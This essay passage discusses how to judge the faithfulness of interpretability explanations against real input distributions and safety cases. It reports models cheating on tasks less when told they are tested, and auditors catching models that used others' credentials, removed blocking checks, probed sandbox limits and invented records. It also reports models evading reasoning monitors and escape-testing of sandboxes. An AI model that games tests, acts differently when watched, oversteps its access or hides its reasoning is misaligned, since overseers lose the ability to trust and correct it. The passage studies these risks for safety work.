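*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a task that tempts a model to cheat, run with and without a line at the top stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment covers one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

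Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse in tests than it is in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of "metagaming", in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a test is for. Models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Models with better test results still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models. But if the direction of the error varies, adding a fixed margin to a test result can't correct for evaluation awareness.

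Visible bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its absence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly tested model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR took some comfort in how obvious the cheating was. METR warned that it might worry more if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to evade detection.

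Evaluation awareness can also distort an explanation without lowering its faithfulness score. Suppose researchers want to explain why a model refuses to use someone else's password, and all their prompts look like tests. The model might refuse partly because it recognises a test. If the replacement activations come from prompts that look equally artificial, ablation leaves the signs of a test in place. A circuit could then score close to 1 without the parts that recognise tests, and the researchers would conclude that the model refuses because the password belongs to someone else. Causal scrubbing would miss the error too if every prompt in its dataset looked like a test. Adding prompts that the model doesn't classify as tests would expose the error, but these get harder to find as models classify more prompts as tests.

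### Scoring a narrow task and claiming no more

Researchers disagree about how to respond. The most modest position is to define a task, score the explanation on it and claim nothing else. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that patching results don't describe behaviour outside the prompts used. Claims this narrow can actually be true, and other researchers can check them with the same prompts. They can also lead to discoveries about other inputs. For example, researchers used the IOI circuit to find prompts that confuse GPT-2 small, which would have been harder with a vague claim about how the model understands sentences.

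Narrow results don't add up to a claim about a product. Suppose researchers had explanations, each with an error of 0.01, for a thousand tasks that together cover 60% of a chatbot's traffic. Even if the prompts used to score them matched real ones perfectly, the bound on the total error would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4, or 0.406, nearly all of it from the traffic without an explanation. Someone would also have to decide which requests belong to a covered task, which is close to the unsolved problem of mechanistic anomaly detection.

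The modest position is right for a paper about a circuit. It doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a model, except by making clear that the circuit is not evidence for releasing the model.

### Scoring on real traffic

If the target distribution is real use, the obvious remedy is to score explanations on real conversations. M is then close to 1 and u close to 0, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. Real conversations also contain combinations of instructions, files and misunderstandings that nobody would think to put in a template.

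OpenAI already tests models' behaviour in roughly this way. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has several models continue each one from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. OpenAI also reports results on realistic traffic in system cards. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, describes how that model's card gives scores for several kinds of problem on a "production-like distribution". In principle, researchers could run ablation tests on the same conversations.

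OpenAI acknowledges that observing real use has limits. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also prevent anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. In replayed agent sessions, an inconsistency in the imitated tool responses can allow the model to detect that the session isn't real. OpenAI also notes that its own researchers may use a model differently from other people.

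Many tests of explanations also need replacement inputs that match the scored input in some respects and differ in others. Templates provide these easily, but ordinary text rarely does. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis about a text with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at tokens 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains only one such sequence, so there is nothing to swap it with. Researchers could write matching inputs or have a model generate them, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but the replacement values would then come from artificial text again. Scoring on traffic seems most useful for claims about ordinary use that need only simple replacements, such as claims about whether a dictionary's reconstructions change a model's refusals in real conversations.

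### Covering the worst case

Testing an explanation on a narrow task or a sample of traffic does not support the claim that no user can trigger some behaviour. That claim must hold even for the worst-case input, and some researchers think the purpose of explanations is to cover that case. They argue that if failures are too rare to sample, the only way to find them is to look inside the model for whatever would cause them.

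One version of this idea is relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and developers train the model on them. But the adversary may not be able to produce some important inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a prompt contains the factors of a huge number that nobody can factor today. No tester can write that prompt, though an attacker with better computers might one day. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to show that something inside the model would lead to misbehaviour under some condition, for example by pointing to the part that checks the factors. Chan and colleagues explain that this needs a mechanical procedure for judging arguments about a model's internals, which people wouldn't have to understand themselves. They hoped an improved version of causal scrubbing could provide one.

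Another version is an understanding-based evaluation, in which developers have to show that they know why their model behaves as it does, not just that it tests well. This would push developers to understand a model before they release it. But a faithfulness score can't be the only standard, because an explanation that includes the whole network scores perfectly. An evaluator would also have to reward small explanations and use an adversary like the one Chan and colleagues propose.

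The case for worst-case coverage is strong where attackers or hidden aims are the concern, because we learn almost nothing about either from an average. The main objection is that nobody can achieve it for a large model. Proofs about all inputs have so far worked only for tiny networks, searches can't show that there are no failures, and causal scrubbing tests an explanation only on its dataset. Chan and colleagues call explanations defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn one that has passed every test. Relaxed adversarial training needs firmer explanations than that, or at least an adversary good enough that its failure to overturn an explanation is informative.

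A more achievable claim is that a capable adversary failed to trigger the behaviour with a stated amount of effort. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave, and lets them change tasks and environments and adapt to the model's responses. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, trying to get past sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same auditors find deliberately planted problems. Even an incomplete explanation could help the auditors decide where to look.

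### Judging explanations by what they are good for

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, rejects the project of measuring faithfulness. He doesn't think anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, or that anyone will, and if he is right, it doesn't matter much how one would measure faithfulness. In a review posted under *Causal scrubbing*, he still calls the method's score the most reasonable available measure, by a large margin, of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. But he regards the paper's main contribution as its negative results. Induction heads turned out to be more complicated than many people had claimed, and the method gave mediocre results for IOI. His team gave up interpretability research a few months later, and he is glad it did.

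Shlegeris also says other researchers have made little use of the method because it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes their explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. He thinks the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive.

He recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. One is measurement tampering detection, noticing when a model has made the sensors show success without achieving it, as in ARC's example of the diamond and the camera. Another is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model or person supervises a stronger model and tries to bring out abilities beyond the supervisor's own. A good result on such tasks is useful even if nobody fully understands why the method works. Google, for example, can use the Gemini probes without an explanation of how the model represents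 an attack.

People who replied to the review agreed with much of it but thought it went somewhat too far. One had used a hand-written version of causal scrubbing to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up quite well. Another asked whether people could still find the part of a model that does a task, without labelling what each component means, and put it to practical use. The answer was that Shlegeris meant explanations that people can fully understand. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply directly to circuits that nobody interprets, although many circuit studies attach labels such as "Name Mover".

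The main objection to this position is that practical tasks also have input distributions. A tampering benchmark contains only the kinds of tampering its designers thought of. Kramár and colleagues' ordinary attention probe did well on public datasets but missed most long attacks. Judging methods by their practical results avoids the gap between faithfulness and usefulness, but not the gap between test inputs and real ones.

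Shlegeris seems to be right about monitors and classifiers, because people can measure what they want directly, and a faithfulness score would only be an indirect substitute. The argument is weaker for hidden aims, because there are no confirmed real cases to test a detector on, and artificial ones such as backdoors may work differently. In that case, an explanation of why the model behaves well would add something that detection rates can't, if anyone could produce a faithful enough one.

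### What safety cases let interpretability support

Developers have begun to write down how their evidence is supposed to support a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In an earlier set of sketches, Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's wording, in which the argument is about "a given application in a given environment". Anthropic thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that the argument should ideally end in a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Under either definition, a safety case has to specify the target distribution, or at least the setting that produces it. A faithfulness score can't serve as a step in the argument without that information.

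In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). This makes the distribution problem easier, since the developer chooses the training tasks and can record every attempt. But the model changes throughout the run, so an explanation of an earlier version may no longer be accurate.

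The guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't require anyone to explain how the model works. Developers should, however, track whether a model recognises tests (evaluation awareness) and set thresholds that block further training. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, 卜 adds that a colleague from outside the authors' group writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and that any senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause with targeted ablation or resampling experiments on the training process. These experiments seem to change or repeat parts of the training rather than swap activations, so they would show how a behaviour arose but not which parts of the network produce it.

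By November 2026, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because alignment is less certain then. A sandbox that holds limits a model whatever input it receives, so the safety case doesn't need an explanation that covers every input. It still depends on a different worst-case claim, that the model can't get out, which OpenAI tests by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

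Outside assessors are now checking some of these arguments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026, and argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. Each claim is about a different set of inputs:

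| Claim that Apollo Research will assess | Inputs it concerns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The training tasks | Rewards that favour subversion in ways nobody notices |
| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out | Whatever the testers construct | Situations they didn't think of, and models that recognise tests |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | A finite record of past use | Attempts that the monitors missed |
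| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Cases in which a model does subvert | Such cases are scarce, so testers have to create them |

None of these claims is about what outside users might send next year. People could come closest to settling the claim about internal use, because the inputs already exist and, in principle, someone could review them all. The claim about detectable reasoning became harder to support with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, it evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests.

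Interpretability has a supporting role in safety assessments. Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. *How we measure alignment* lists test results, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing as the evidence behind OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI also plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, and says it draws on interpretability research, monitoring of training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the low rating for misalignment but complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are ultimately based on "vibes". There seems to be no published rule for what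 faithfulness score would change such a decision.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably still the most informative use of interpretability in a system card. Anthropic found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features in test scenarios, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

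This experiment gets closer than behavioural testing to the inputs on which a claim about hidden aims should be tested. Testers can't easily write a prompt that the model takes to be real, but they can keep the prompt and weaken the model's internal signal that it is a test. The results apply to the scenarios Anthropic tried, and the researchers could suppress only the features they had found, so the model may have recognised some tests in other ways. The suppression might also have put the model into a state that no real input produces, as Grant and colleagues found for other interventions. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Researchers could check how realistic the altered state is by comparing the model's activations under suppression with its activations in real conversations, on tasks as similar as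 possible to those in the tests.
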